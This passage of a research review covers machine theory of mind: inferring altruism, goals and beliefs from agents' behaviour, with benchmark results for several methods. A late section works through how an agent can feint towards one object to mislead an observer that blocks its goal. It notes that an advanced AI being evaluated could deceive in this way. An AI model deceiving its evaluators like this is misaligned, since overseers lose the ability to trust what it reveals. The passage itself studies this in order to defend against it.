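$$D = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\sigma(a)}$$

If an agent chooses Y 70% of the time and a candidate implies 50%, *D* is 0.08. If a candidate implies 20%, *D* is 0.58. With *c* at 10, the first candidate receives about 150 times the weight of the second. The full gap is found by adding *D* over all states for each agent and taking the largest total.

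### Random games

Villin and Dimitrakakis first tested the methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. They drew each agent's altruism level from the range −5 to 5 and gave the agent a reward of 1 for a random selection of states and actions. Four agents were available, so there were four possible groups of three. Every method received 200 records of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided equally among the four.

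They compared their methods with two existing ones, Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning (MAMQL) and Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MAAIRL), which they adapted to the altruism model. The table gives the squared error in the altruism level, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
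| Policy-oriented, imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct reward posterior | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

With one group instead of four, the best method's error was about fifteen times larger, and its error for the agents' own rewards was about seven times larger. The existing methods could use only one group, so the right-hand column gives the fair comparison. Even there, MAMQL did worse than the policy-oriented method with the stability gap, although Villin and Dimitrakakis gave both existing methods the true β.

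An error of 0.024 is larger than it looks because the range of altruism levels was wide. If random guessing means drawing a level uniformly from that range, 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 in the altruism level, and 0.352 to about 2.4. With an error of 0.6, the model could confuse a selfish agent with one that would choose Y for B's sake.

The direct method did nearly as well with one group as with four. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about what behaviour alone can establish. A Bayesian method can also use its prior to choose among answers that fit the behaviour. The agents also followed the equilibrium that the direct method assumes. In smaller games with four players, the direct method was less reliable and got worse as the data grew. Villin and Dimitrakakis suspect that more data makes an equilibrium harder to fit.

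Those smaller games had six agents and so fifteen possible groups. Inferring altruism from one group was extremely difficult, and using five groups made it much easier. Adding still more groups had a drawback, because the total amount of data stayed the same and each group had fewer records.

### The cooking task

The second experiment measured what happens when someone acts on the inferred rewards. It used a small simulated kitchen modelled on Overcooked, with 3,420 states. Three chefs worked in pairs. One was rewarded for delivering dishes, one for cooking, and one for both. Their altruism levels were between −0.25 and 0, so they were slightly hostile to one another and might, for instance, block the cooking pot.

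Villin and Dimitrakakis gave each method 1,000 records of the chefs at work. They then replaced one chef with an artificial partner that used the inferred rewards, and set its altruism to levels from −8 to 8. The remaining chef pursued its own true reward selfishly. If the inferred rewards were right, increasing the partner's altruism should have helped this chef as much as it would have if the partner had known the true rewards.

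With the policy-oriented method and three groups, raising the artificial partner's altruism level helped the remaining chef. The partner behaved almost exactly like the fully informed one at every altruism level, although the method had observed only hostile chefs. With MAMQL's inferred rewards, raising the altruism level did not help the remaining chef and in some cases made it worse off.

A partner designed to be kind can do harm if its designer misjudges what others want. Suppose a hostile chef stands in front of the pot to stop a colleague from cooking. An observer that mistakes this hostility for a preference will infer that the chef likes standing there. A partner built to please the chef based on that inference will then leave the chef room by the pot when it should be bringing ingredients.

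The scaled error in the remaining chef's total reward was 0.025 for the policy-oriented method with three groups, 0.330 for the same method with one group, and 0.450 for MAMQL, also with one group. Most of the advantage therefore came from observing more pairs. Since the chefs' altruism levels were within 0.25 of each other, the experiment mainly tests whether a method recovers the chefs' own rewards. It provides little evidence about whether the method can distinguish an altruist from a hostile agent.

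### What the altruism model assumes

The model assumes that agents know each other's own rewards. This is plausible for old colleagues but not for strangers, whose behaviour would change as they learned about each other. The model also assumes that an agent's altruism level never changes and is the same towards everyone, which excludes friendships, grudges and gratitude.

A less obvious assumption is that all agents share the same β. Altruism compares one agent's rewards with another's, and a shared β puts those rewards on the same scale. Suppose B is selfish and its rewards are half as large as the observer thinks, but its β is twice as large. B would behave exactly the same, but A's sacrifices would bring B only half as much reward, so they would imply twice the altruism level. In a grid world, the experimenter can give all agents the same β.

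Villin and Dimitrakakis limited their experiments to worlds small enough to handle without neural networks, and all their agents were simulated. Their observer knows the rules of the world and the form of the altruism model. Unlike ToMnet, it does not learn from a population of agents. Its success shows that the behaviour contains enough information to recover altruism, but a neural observer trained only to predict actions might still fail to do so.

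### Helping and hindering

In earlier work, *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) modelled how people infer a simpler social motive: whether one agent is helping or hindering another, for example when the other is trying to climb a hill or open a box. Their model observer inverts a multi-agent planner, assuming that each agent acts approximately rationally given the obstacles around it and its own model of the other agents.

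An agent standing in a doorway may just be passing through. If its partner turns towards another door and the agent moves to block that one too, a wish to hinder the partner explains its path better than any destination of its own would. Ullman and colleagues compared their inverted planner with a simpler model based on perceptual cues, and the inverted planner matched people's judgements better. Cues such as distance can mislead because a helper and a hinderer may both stay close to the other agent.

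Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, gave agents a goal of their own and a social goal at the same time. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal description of a world with states, actions and rewards.) In a Social MDP, an agent's reward is

$$R_i^{\,l} = r_i + \chi_{ij}\,\tilde{R}_j^{\,l-1} - \text{cost}$$

The social weight χ plays the same role as λ, and the tilde marks agent *i*'s estimate of agent *j*'s reward. The level *l* is the depth of social reasoning. An agent at level 0 ignores the other's goals. At level 1 it infers what the other wants for itself. At level 2 it also infers whether the other wants to help or hinder, so the estimated reward includes the other agent's social motives. An altruist at level 2 in this model would therefore care about satisfying a hostile partner's spite, whereas an altruist in the model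 of Villin and Dimitrakakis cares only about the partner's own reward.

Tejwani and colleagues tested the model with two robots on a 10-by-10 grid. Each robot's goal was to move a watering can to a flower or a tree. In one scenario, a red robot carried the yellow robot's can towards the tree. At level 1, the yellow robot didn't recognize this as help and followed the red one, while at level 2 it did and went straight to where they could meet. In another scenario, the red robot aimed to get in the yellow robot's way. The yellow robot kept trying and failing to move the lighter can at level 1, but switched to the heavier one at level 2.

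The researchers gave each of the two robots one of seven social weights from −2 to 2, and gave the pair either the same destination or different ones, for a total of 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 scenarios. They then compared the inferred goals with the true ones near the end of each scenario. They also asked twelve people to judge ten videos. The table gives the correlations.

| Model | True social weight | True goal of its own | People's judgements of social weight |
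|---|---|---|---|
| Social MDP | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Inverse planning, from Ullman and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Perceptual cues | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The gain over the earlier planner is modest, and the comparison favours the Social MDP because the robots' behaviour came from the same model. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the inferred weights are the right size. An observer that inferred half the true weight in every scenario would score a perfect 1 but badly underestimate how much a robot would sacrifice.

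### Search and rescue

In the experiments of Villin and Dimitrakakis, the agents know one another's rewards from the start. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) drops this assumption. Its method, MIRL-ToM, starts with a list of reward functions that a teammate might have, called profiles. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which profile each agent would have attributed to its teammate at each step. It then infers each agent's rewards separately, simulating the teammate according to those changing beliefs.

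Wu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated agents searching a grid for victims. The Medic could treat victims and call for help, while the Explorer could only search and assist. Both had to be in the same place to evacuate a victim. They recorded 16 episodes of 25 steps and tried several sets of profiles. The table gives the Explorer's reward weights.

| Source of the weights | Going to a teammate who calls | Searching | Evacuating |
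|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Inferred, with the Medic's true rewards given | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Inferred, with profiles: true, opposite, random | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Inferred, with profiles: random, task only, social only | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The weight on answering a call comes closest to representing a willingness to help, and estimates of it range from 0.01 to 0.62. Yet agents trained on the inferred weights behaved much like the original Explorer. Wu and colleagues counted how often each agent performed each of the weighted actions. The counts differed from the original Explorer's by a total of 1.3 to 3.1, compared with 2.3 for new episodes generated with the true weights.

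This is partly because evacuation requires both agents, so an Explorer that cares only about evacuating victims also has a reason to go to the Medic. The profiles didn't distinguish these motives either, since the method assigned about equal probability to a task-oriented Explorer and a socially oriented one. A trial in which the Explorer gets no reward of its own for answering the call would separate the two motives.

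The results also depended on the choice of profiles. When the method assumed each teammate had the opposite of its true goals, the inferred weights never settled. The method still reproduced the agents' behaviour fairly well when the true profile was missing from the list, and when the agents had to learn about each other during the task.

### What the helper knows

An act is evidence of altruism only if the agent expects it to help. Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, studied how people take this into account. In their experiments, A takes two treats from a box of two brownies and two cupcakes, and B gets the rest. The model resembles the altruism formula, but uses the reward A expects B to get, given what A knows.

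Suppose a person gets 1 from a favourite treat and 0.4 from the other kind, and a second treat of the same kind is worth half as much as the first. A prefers brownies. Taking both brownies gives A 1.5, and taking one of each gives A 1.4. If A doesn't know which treat B prefers, two leftover cupcakes are worth 1.05 to B on average, and one of each is worth 1.4. Taking one of each gives A 0.1 less and B 0.35 more on average, so A does it if its altruism level is above about 0.29. If A knows that B prefers cupcakes, taking both brownies is best for both of them.

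People's judgements followed this pattern. When A didn't know B's tastes, participants thought A cared about B if it took one brownie and one cupcake, and was selfish if it took both brownies. When A knew that B preferred cupcakes, they thought A cared about both itself and B if it took both brownies, and didn't care about B if it took one of each. In two experiments with 40 participants each, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.89 and 0.87.

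Davis and colleagues also tested two shortcuts that an artificial observer might learn. One equates altruism with how much the agent gave up, and the other with how much the partner received. In the second experiment, the first shortcut had a correlation of 0.58 with people's judgements, and the second had a correlation of 0.01. An experimenter can compare an observer against both shortcuts, and include trials where an agent helps without giving anything up or makes a sacrifice that benefits nobody.

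### Conditional cooperation

Many agents cooperate only with partners that cooperate too. Such an agent has no fixed altruism level, because its concern for a partner depends on how that partner has behaved. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, model this with the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize, is

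$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} B_{ij}\,R_j$$

*R<sub>i</sub>* and *R<sub>j</sub>* are the agents' own payoffs. *B<sub>ij</sub>* is agent *i*'s belief, from 0 to 1, that agent *j* is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. This belief serves as the altruism level, which now changes with experience. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare the Bayesian Reciprocator with a selfish agent, which gives others' payoffs a weight of 0, and an unconditional altruist, which gives them a weight of 1.

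In one of their games, a player can give up 1 so that another player gets 3, or keep everything. Giving is worth −1 + 3*B* to a Reciprocator, where *B* is its belief that its partner is also a Reciprocator, so it gives if *B* is above one third. *B* starts at 0.5, with the rest divided equally between the other two types. If agents make the wrong choice 5% of the time, *B* rises to 0.66 after the partner gives at the first opportunity, but falls to 0.09 if the partner keeps everything, and the Reciprocator then stops giving.

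An observer therefore has to interpret each action in light of earlier ones. If Alice keeps at the start, she is probably selfish. If she keeps after Bob has kept, she may be selfish or reciprocating. If she gives even though Bob has just kept, she is probably an unconditional altruist. To judge her fairly, the observer must infer what Alice believes about Bob, including what she thinks he believes about her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless chain of such beliefs by tracking what each set of players has observed together.

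The test measured how quickly a Reciprocator identifies its partner's type over 20 interactions with changing costs and benefits. It often recognized selfish partners after just a few. It took longer to tell an unconditional altruist from another Reciprocator, because both begin by cooperating. When all ten members of a group could watch each other, it learned the difference faster, because altruists kept giving to players that everyone knew were selfish.

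Conditional cooperation may be common in populations that adapt over time. In evolutionary simulations with a 2.5% error rate, selfish agents prevailed when pairs met once or twice, but Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met three or more times.

An observer that assumes a fixed altruism level will misread such agents. In the giving game, no single level fits a Reciprocator's behaviour, because giving to a cooperative partner implies a level above one third and refusing to give to a selfish partner implies a level below one third. Allowing a separate level for each partner would fit the data, but it would not distinguish reciprocity from favouritism. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can keep the partner the same and change its past behaviour, for example by programming it to help in some sessions and refuse in others.

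### Trials that separate the motives

Even a selfish agent may cooperate if it plans ahead. In the giving game, paying 1 now is worthwhile if the probability that the partner will repay 3 is above one third. This motive disappears in the last round if the agent knows that the round is the last and that nobody else will hear of its choice.

The choice between X and Y can test for all of these motives. As before, X gives the agent 1 and its partner nothing, while Y gives the agent 0.6 and the partner 1. An agent with a taste for Y gets 1.1 from it instead of 0.6. The table shows what each kind of agent would choose, assuming that the altruist's level is above 0.4 and that the selfish planner expects a helpful partner to return the favour.

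| Trial | Likes Y | Altruist | Reciprocator | Selfish planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of many rounds | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Partner with the opposite tastes | Y | X | X | X |
| Partner that has refused to help | Y | Y | X | X |
| Last round with a helpful partner | Y | Y | Y | X |

All four agents look equally cooperative in the first round, but each has a different pattern over the four trials. The agents should be of equal rank, or the objects should be out of the partner's reach, so that the agent does not choose Y merely to avoid a contest over X.

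These trials identify the kind of motive but not its strength. To test whether an observer has learned an agent's altruism level, the experimenter can introduce a partner that gains only 0.5 from Y. For an agent with an altruism level of 0.6, Y is then worth 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so it takes X. For an agent with a level of 0.9, Y is worth 1.05, so it still takes Y. An observer that has learned only that both agents are generous will predict the same choice for both and be wrong about one of them.

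## Test whether results carry over to complex settings

In a grid test, the observer usually sees the whole board, has a short list of things the agent might want, and has trained on many similar agents, while the agent acts as if nobody were watching. An observer of people or advanced AI systems would have few of these advantages. Researchers have built tests that remove some of them, but rarely all at once.

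An observer without a full view has to estimate what happened out of sight, and if it gets this wrong, it can misjudge an agent's motives. For example, an agent that suddenly turns round may have changed its mind, or it may have learned something the observer missed. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) limits what each agent can hear, so each agent has to guess what the others have told one another.

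A Bayesian observer with an incomplete list of goals still divides all its probability among the goals on that list. If it considers only four coloured objects as goals, and the agent walks to a charging point beside the green one, the observer becomes confident that the agent likes green. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose a new set of candidate goals for each case.

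A neural observer may treat an unfamiliar kind of agent as one of the kinds it was trained on. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests observers on situations that differ systematically from their training. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the observer no practice with its opponents.

An agent that knows it is being watched may choose its actions partly for their effect on the observer. Cross and colleagues use games in which some opponents adapt to how others play, but adapting is different from trying to mislead.

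Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits for ToMnet. Their definitions allow the observer a partial or noisy view, but in their experiments it had unrestricted access to the board, and they had not yet tried richer settings. Gandhi and colleagues add that ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same distribution, which makes it hard to measure how flexible the network was.

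### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark is the closest to the original grids. Simple shapes move around a board, which the observer sees in full from above. The benchmark borrows its method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events they did not expect. In each episode, the observer watches eight trials that introduce an agent, then a test trial with either an expected or an unexpected outcome. Gandhi and colleagues designed most of the unexpected outcomes to look more like the earlier trials than the expected ones do, so an observer relying on appearances would choose wrongly.

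In the preference task, for example, an agent goes eight times to the same object, which is always in roughly the same place. The two objects then trade places. An observer that understands the agent's preference should expect the agent to go to the same object in its new place. In the unexpected outcome, the agent repeats its usual path and arrives at the other object. The psychologist Amanda Woodward did a similar experiment in 1998 with a hand that reached for a ball or a toy bear. Infants of five and nine months looked longer when the hand reached to its usual place and so reached for the other toy.

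The benchmark provides 28,000 training episodes, but none combines the skills as the tests require. In 10,000 of them, an agent walks to a single object. In another 10,000, it repeatedly chooses between two objects right next to it. The rest introduce a change of agent, or a barrier that the agent can remove with a key. To pass the preference task, an observer has to combine what it learned about walking with what it learned about choosing.

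Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks that follow ToMnet in summarizing an agent's past as an embedding. Two predicted the agent's next action and one predicted the next video frame. They defined a network's surprise on a test trial as its largest prediction error at any step. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which surprise was higher for the unexpected outcome. Guessing would score 50%.

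| Task | Action model, feedforward | Action model, recurrent | Video model, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent prefers an object, not a place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Preference belongs to one agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Favourite is out of reach | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Shortest path, against the familiar path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Shortest path, against a path of equal duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
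| No efficiency expected of an irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Key ignored when there is no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Key ignored when the barrier blocks nothing | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Key fetched only when the barrier blocks the object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

The score of 26.3% is well below chance because that network learned the location the agent went to instead of the object it chose. The recurrent networks did not use the agent's preference and predicted the closer object in about 70% of trials. This nearest-object shortcut appeared even though all three networks had learned the training task about preferences. The high scores for shortest paths are also less impressive than they look, because the recurrent networks predicted efficient movement almost as strongly for agents that had already wandered for no reason.

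These results show that networks of this kind did not recombine what they had learned. ToMnet's design may still be able to learn preferences at a distance, because ToMnet had trained on agents that walked across the board to their favourites. The comparison with infants is also indirect, because Gandhi and colleagues relied on earlier studies, many of which used live actors or richer animations, and left testing infants on their own videos to future work. They point out that infants probably need only the eight introductory trials, not thousands of training episodes.

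A Bayesian observer may be better suited to the benchmark. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) claims in its title to have solved it. A hierarchical Bayesian model has a prior over what agents in general are like and a separate estimate for each individual, so it can learn one agent's preferences from a few trials. But the model's designers build in the idea that agents have goals and preferences, while the neural networks had to learn that idea from examples.

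### Acting on what others know

In Sclar and colleagues' SymmToM environment, every agent is both an observer and a target. Three or four agents move around a board 6 or 12 squares wide, and each begins with some pieces of information. On every turn, an agent can move one square and say one piece aloud. It earns reward by exchanging pieces that the listener lacks. Agents can see the whole board but hear only their immediate neighbours. An agent that has collected every piece can go to its recharge base, where it gains a large reward and forgets what the others told it.

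The agents' goal is public, so they have to infer only what the others know, not what they want. Sclar and colleagues gave some agents a table of who knows which piece. If A hears B say piece 3 and sees C standing next to B, A records that C now knows piece 3. For conversations out of earshot, one version assumes that nothing was said, another assumes that the speaker chose the piece that the fewest listeners knew, and a third estimates probabilities.

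The researchers compared these agents with an oracle that received everyone's true knowledge and a simple programmed strategy of meeting in the centre and taking turns to speak. The table shows the average reward per agent in three of the twelve settings.

| Agents, board width, pieces | Programmed strategy | Oracle | Best agent with a table | No table or memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 4 | 60 | 70 | 40 | 34 |
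| 3, 12, 6 | 58 | 40 | 61 | 33 |
| 4, 12, 12 | 99 | 33 | 16 | 14 |

On average, the oracle earned 127% more than the agents without a table or memory, so knowing what others know is valuable in this game. But in the largest setting, the oracle earned only a third as much as the programmed strategy. The oracle had nothing left to infer, so its lower reward must have come from difficulty learning what to do. Reward in such a game depends on both inference and planning, so an experimenter needs an oracle to separate them.

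Sclar and colleagues also staged several situations to test particular kinds of reasoning. In one, an agent had to anticipate where a second agent would go, given what the second believed about a third. This test evidently does not require reasoning about nested beliefs, the ability it was designed to measure. Agents passed about three quarters of the time, but so did agents with no memory and no table (74%) and the oracle (76%). Sclar and colleagues suggest that the agents could respond to the other agent's movements as it approached.

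### Inferring a partner's strategy

Hypothetical Minds uses a language model to play four games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments. The games are cooperative cooking, the prisoner's dilemma, and two versions of Running With Scissors, which is rock, paper, scissors played on a map. Each player has a limited view. The 30 test scenarios pair the system with programmed players, and its instructions contain no information about their strategies.

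The language model writes several guesses about another player's strategy in plain English, such as "always defects". It uses each guess to predict what that player will do next. A correct prediction earns the guess a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one −1, and the value *V* of the guess changes by

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

The system plans around a guess once its value reaches 0.7. Starting from 0, four correct predictions in a row raise the value to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. A wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, and the guess needs three more correct predictions to reach 0.7 again. This lets the system respond quickly when an opponent changes strategy. But a guess has to be right 85% of the time for its value to average 0.7, so the threshold can reject a true description of a player who often acts at random.

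Cross and colleagues report that Hypothetical Minds did better than other language-model agents in most scenarios of every game. It also beat agents trained by reinforcement learning in three of the four games, although some of these had trained for more than a billion steps. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that testing and refining its guesses was critical.

This is good evidence that a system can infer and use a stranger's strategy without training on similar players. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a player who always defects could have many reasons. The experiment also leaves out much of the difficulty of seeing and moving in a complex world, because the system receives a written description of what it can see and ordinary code plans its path to each destination.

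### Language models that infer goals from actions

Several recent observers keep the Bayesian method but use a language model in place of a hand-written planner. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) compares two goals by how probable each makes the actions. With beliefs left out, the calculation is

$$\log\frac{P(g_1 \mid \text{actions})}{P(g_2 \mid \text{actions})} = \log\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} + \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid g_1)}{\pi(a_t \mid g_2)}$$

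The language model supplies π, the probability of each action given a goal. Suppose someone in a kitchen opens the fridge and then a cupboard. If the model gives these actions probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 for a person making dinner, and 0.1 and 0.2 for a person tidying up, dinner becomes six times as likely as tidying. This requires no hand-written rules about how people act in kitchens, but small errors accumulate. If the model overstates the ratio by 20% at every step, the odds are wrong by a factor of 38 after twenty steps. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) also combines a language model with inverse planning.

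AutoToM also automates the choice of what to infer. Its language model reads a story, lists the events and proposes a small model that may include the character's goal, belief or observations. It then suggests possible values for each of these and estimates the probabilities that link them. If the answer remains uncertain, the system adds another variable or an earlier event. It scores each model by

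$$U = -H - \alpha\,|M|$$

where *H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, |*M*| is the number of mental variables, and α is the cost of each one.

In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses, which a monkey then damages without her seeing. She begins to arrange them. The first model leaves out her actions and assigns a probability of 0.5 to her believing the roses are fresh. Its utility is −0.733, the negative of its entropy (0.693) minus a penalty of 0.04. The system then adds her action and her goal to the model. If this larger model gave a probability of 0.95, its entropy would fall to 0.199, which would easily make up for a slightly larger penalty. However, the utility rewards confidence even when the model is wrong.

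Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions. ToMi, BigToM and Hi-ToM consist of stories. MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM combine video and text, and the researchers converted the video to text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro alone | 71.9 | 86.3 | 50.8 | 62.2 | 57.5 |
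| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3 | 86.9 | 75.5 | 81.4 | 72.5 |
| AutoToM with models specified by hand | 88.8 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 84.0 | 74.0 |

The comparison with GPT-4o alone is the most useful, because AutoToM uses the same language model and scores 31.5 percentage points higher on MMToM-QA. The absolute scores date from early 2025, and newer language models may do much better with or without the Bayesian method. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harder test on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly above chance, but those models are also outdated.

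Success on one benchmark can transfer poorly to another. BIP-ALM, an earlier observer in the same comparison, was designed for questions like those in MMToM-QA. It scored 76.7% there but 33.9% on MuMA-ToM, which involves several people. AutoToM did well on both, but the questions it is given can come with possible answers, as Kavya's did, so it does not always have to generate the correct goal itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes generates irrelevant possibilities or wrongly estimates the probabilities of similar ones.

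### Stating a goal and acting on it

An observer that answers such questions correctly may still fail to use its answers when it acts. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They argue that most benchmarks for language models measure only literal theory of mind, because researchers copied them from tests for people. A person who knows what an opponent will do normally uses that knowledge, but a language model might not.

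The researchers' simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player that chooses at random has a regret of 1 per round. The researchers also calculated the regret of a player that always played the best reply to the model's predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
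|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

LLAMA-2 predicted the partner almost perfectly but played almost as badly as a random player. The distilled DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason at length before answering, played well but predicted badly when asked. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither ability implies the other. The DeepSeek model's good play did not extend far, since it had a regret of 0.906 against a partner that responded to its moves.

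A model may fail to use its prediction, or it may be unable to work out the best reply. To separate these explanations, Riemer and colleagues told LLAMA-3 70B what its partner was about to do. Its regret was 0.238, and 0.153 when the prompt also emphasized maximizing reward. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two prompts produced regrets of 0.839 and 0.767, compared with 0.086 for the simple program. Bad inference cannot explain these failures, because the model had been told its partner's next move. The researchers suggest that the model has difficulty reasoning over a long record of past rounds and payoffs.

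In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains more by defecting, at its partner's expense. A model that cooperates out of generosity would therefore show regret, because the measure counts only the model's own reward. Riemer and colleagues also tested competitive and cooperative games, partly to check whether generosity explained the results.

They also answer several objections. One is that playing each move equally often is the equilibrium strategy in rock, paper, scissors, and no opponent can exploit it. They agree that this makes sense against optimal players, but not against a partner that always plays rock. They also agree that prediction is enough when a person makes the decision, and that fine-tuning would easily solve their small games. But companies generally don't retrain a model for every user, so the model has to adapt from the conversation alone.

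More recent work has taken up the same problem, including *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026). *ToMAS* (2026) cites a study of simulated households in which frontier models could report their partners' beliefs yet scored 0% on hard tasks that required using those beliefs. It also warns that some coordination failures come from tools or communication rules, and that capable models sometimes cooperate poorly even when they lose nothing by helping.

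The criticism matters more when one network both infers and acts, as in the Overcooked agents that Cao probed, than when an observer only supplies inferences to a separate planner. The artificial chef of Villin and Dimitrakakis, for example, was designed to act on inferred rewards. An experimenter can test a network that does both jobs by asking it what its partner's goal is and watching what it does, then telling it the true goal and watching again. If it still acts badly even then, better inference would not help.

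### Values that people never show

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that behaviour reveals only a small part of what people care about. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to run away from one, so no amount of watching him would reveal this value. He calls the task of predicting such values the value generalization problem, and he thinks it becomes more serious as AI systems become able to bring about more outcomes.

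Predicting how a person would value new technologies or unprecedented catastrophes is a separate problem from identifiability, because an observer that had correctly inferred everything the person's behaviour implied would still have to make that prediction. De Font-Reaulx doubts that statistics about other people can solve this problem, because many situations are too personal to have close precedents and some have none.

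His answer is that people value most things for the sake of other things, so an observer can infer one value from another. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where *r(o)* is its intrinsic value and Impact is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of another outcome *x<sub>i</sub>*. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would lower her risk from 20% to 5%. The expected value of her winter rises from −2 to −0.5, so being vaccinated is worth 1.5 to her. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. An observer that simply recorded vaccination as rewarding would miss this, and could not infer that she also wants to avoid the flu.

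The argument is a reason to doubt grid benchmarks in which the agent's values are a complete list of numbers for a few objects, because an observer can get a perfect score on them without predicting the value of anything new. Other grid benchmarks can avoid this problem. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, for example, the key has value only as a way to reach an object, so an observer should expect the agent to ignore it when nothing is in the way. The neural networks often got this wrong, particularly when some barriers blocked the object and others did not.

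In a further test, an experimenter could let the observer watch an agent choose pink many times, then present a new board with a lever that opens a short route to pink. If the observer knows what the lever does, it should predict that the agent will pull it, even though no agent has ever seen a lever. It should also predict that a second agent, which prefers blue, will leave the lever alone.

De Font-Reaulx's solution depends on knowing the person's beliefs about causes, which the observer would also have to infer. It also cannot supply *r(o)* for something a person would value for its own sake. Knowing that someone likes pink and needs levers to reach it gives no information about whether they would enjoy an unfamiliar yellow object. His scorpion example is persuasive partly because nearly everyone dislikes scorpions, so an observer could also get it right from general knowledge about people.

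### Targets that mislead the observer

An agent's behaviour can be poor evidence of its goals if the agent benefits from being misunderstood. Suppose an agent values orange at 0.7 and green at 0.2 and loses 0.01 per step, and an observer will block whichever object it thinks the agent wants. The agent can step towards green, wait for the observer to block green, and then go to orange. If this takes two extra steps, the agent loses 0.02 but gains 0.5 by getting orange instead of green.

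An observer that expects honesty makes exactly the wrong inference. Suppose it assumes that agents take their first step towards their favourite 90% of the time, and that orange and green are equally likely favourites. After one step towards green, it gives green a probability of 0.9. If it knew that orange-lovers pretend half the time, while green-lovers still step towards green 90% of the time, the same step would raise green only to

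$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5} = 0.64$$

If orange-lovers pretended 90% of the time, the step would carry no information.

A good deceiver acts just like an honest agent until it is too late for the observer to respond, so more observation of the same kind does not help. The experimenter can instead discourage pretending by raising the penalty for each step. With a penalty of 0.01, the agent in the example would accept almost 50 extra steps to protect its reward, which is more than most grid worlds require, but with a penalty of 0.1 it would accept fewer than five. The experimenter can also compare how the agent behaves when the observer can and cannot block an object, since only a deceiver has a reason to act differently. This comparison fails if the agent also pretends when the observer cannot block the object, for instance because it expects the observer to use what it learns later.

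Training on honest agents gives a neural observer no examples of deception. Adding deceptive agents to the training population would help with deception of the same kind, but a more capable agent could invent a new way to deceive. Success with agents that are indifferent to being observed is therefore especially weak evidence that an observer could infer the goals of an advanced AI system that knows it is being evaluated and gains from a favourable result.

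### What a toy result can support

A grid experiment can show that an architecture is able to learn an inference. For instance, ToMnet's embeddings showed that a network trained only to predict behaviour can extract a preference. One clear example is enough for this kind of claim, provided the experimenter has ruled out shortcuts.

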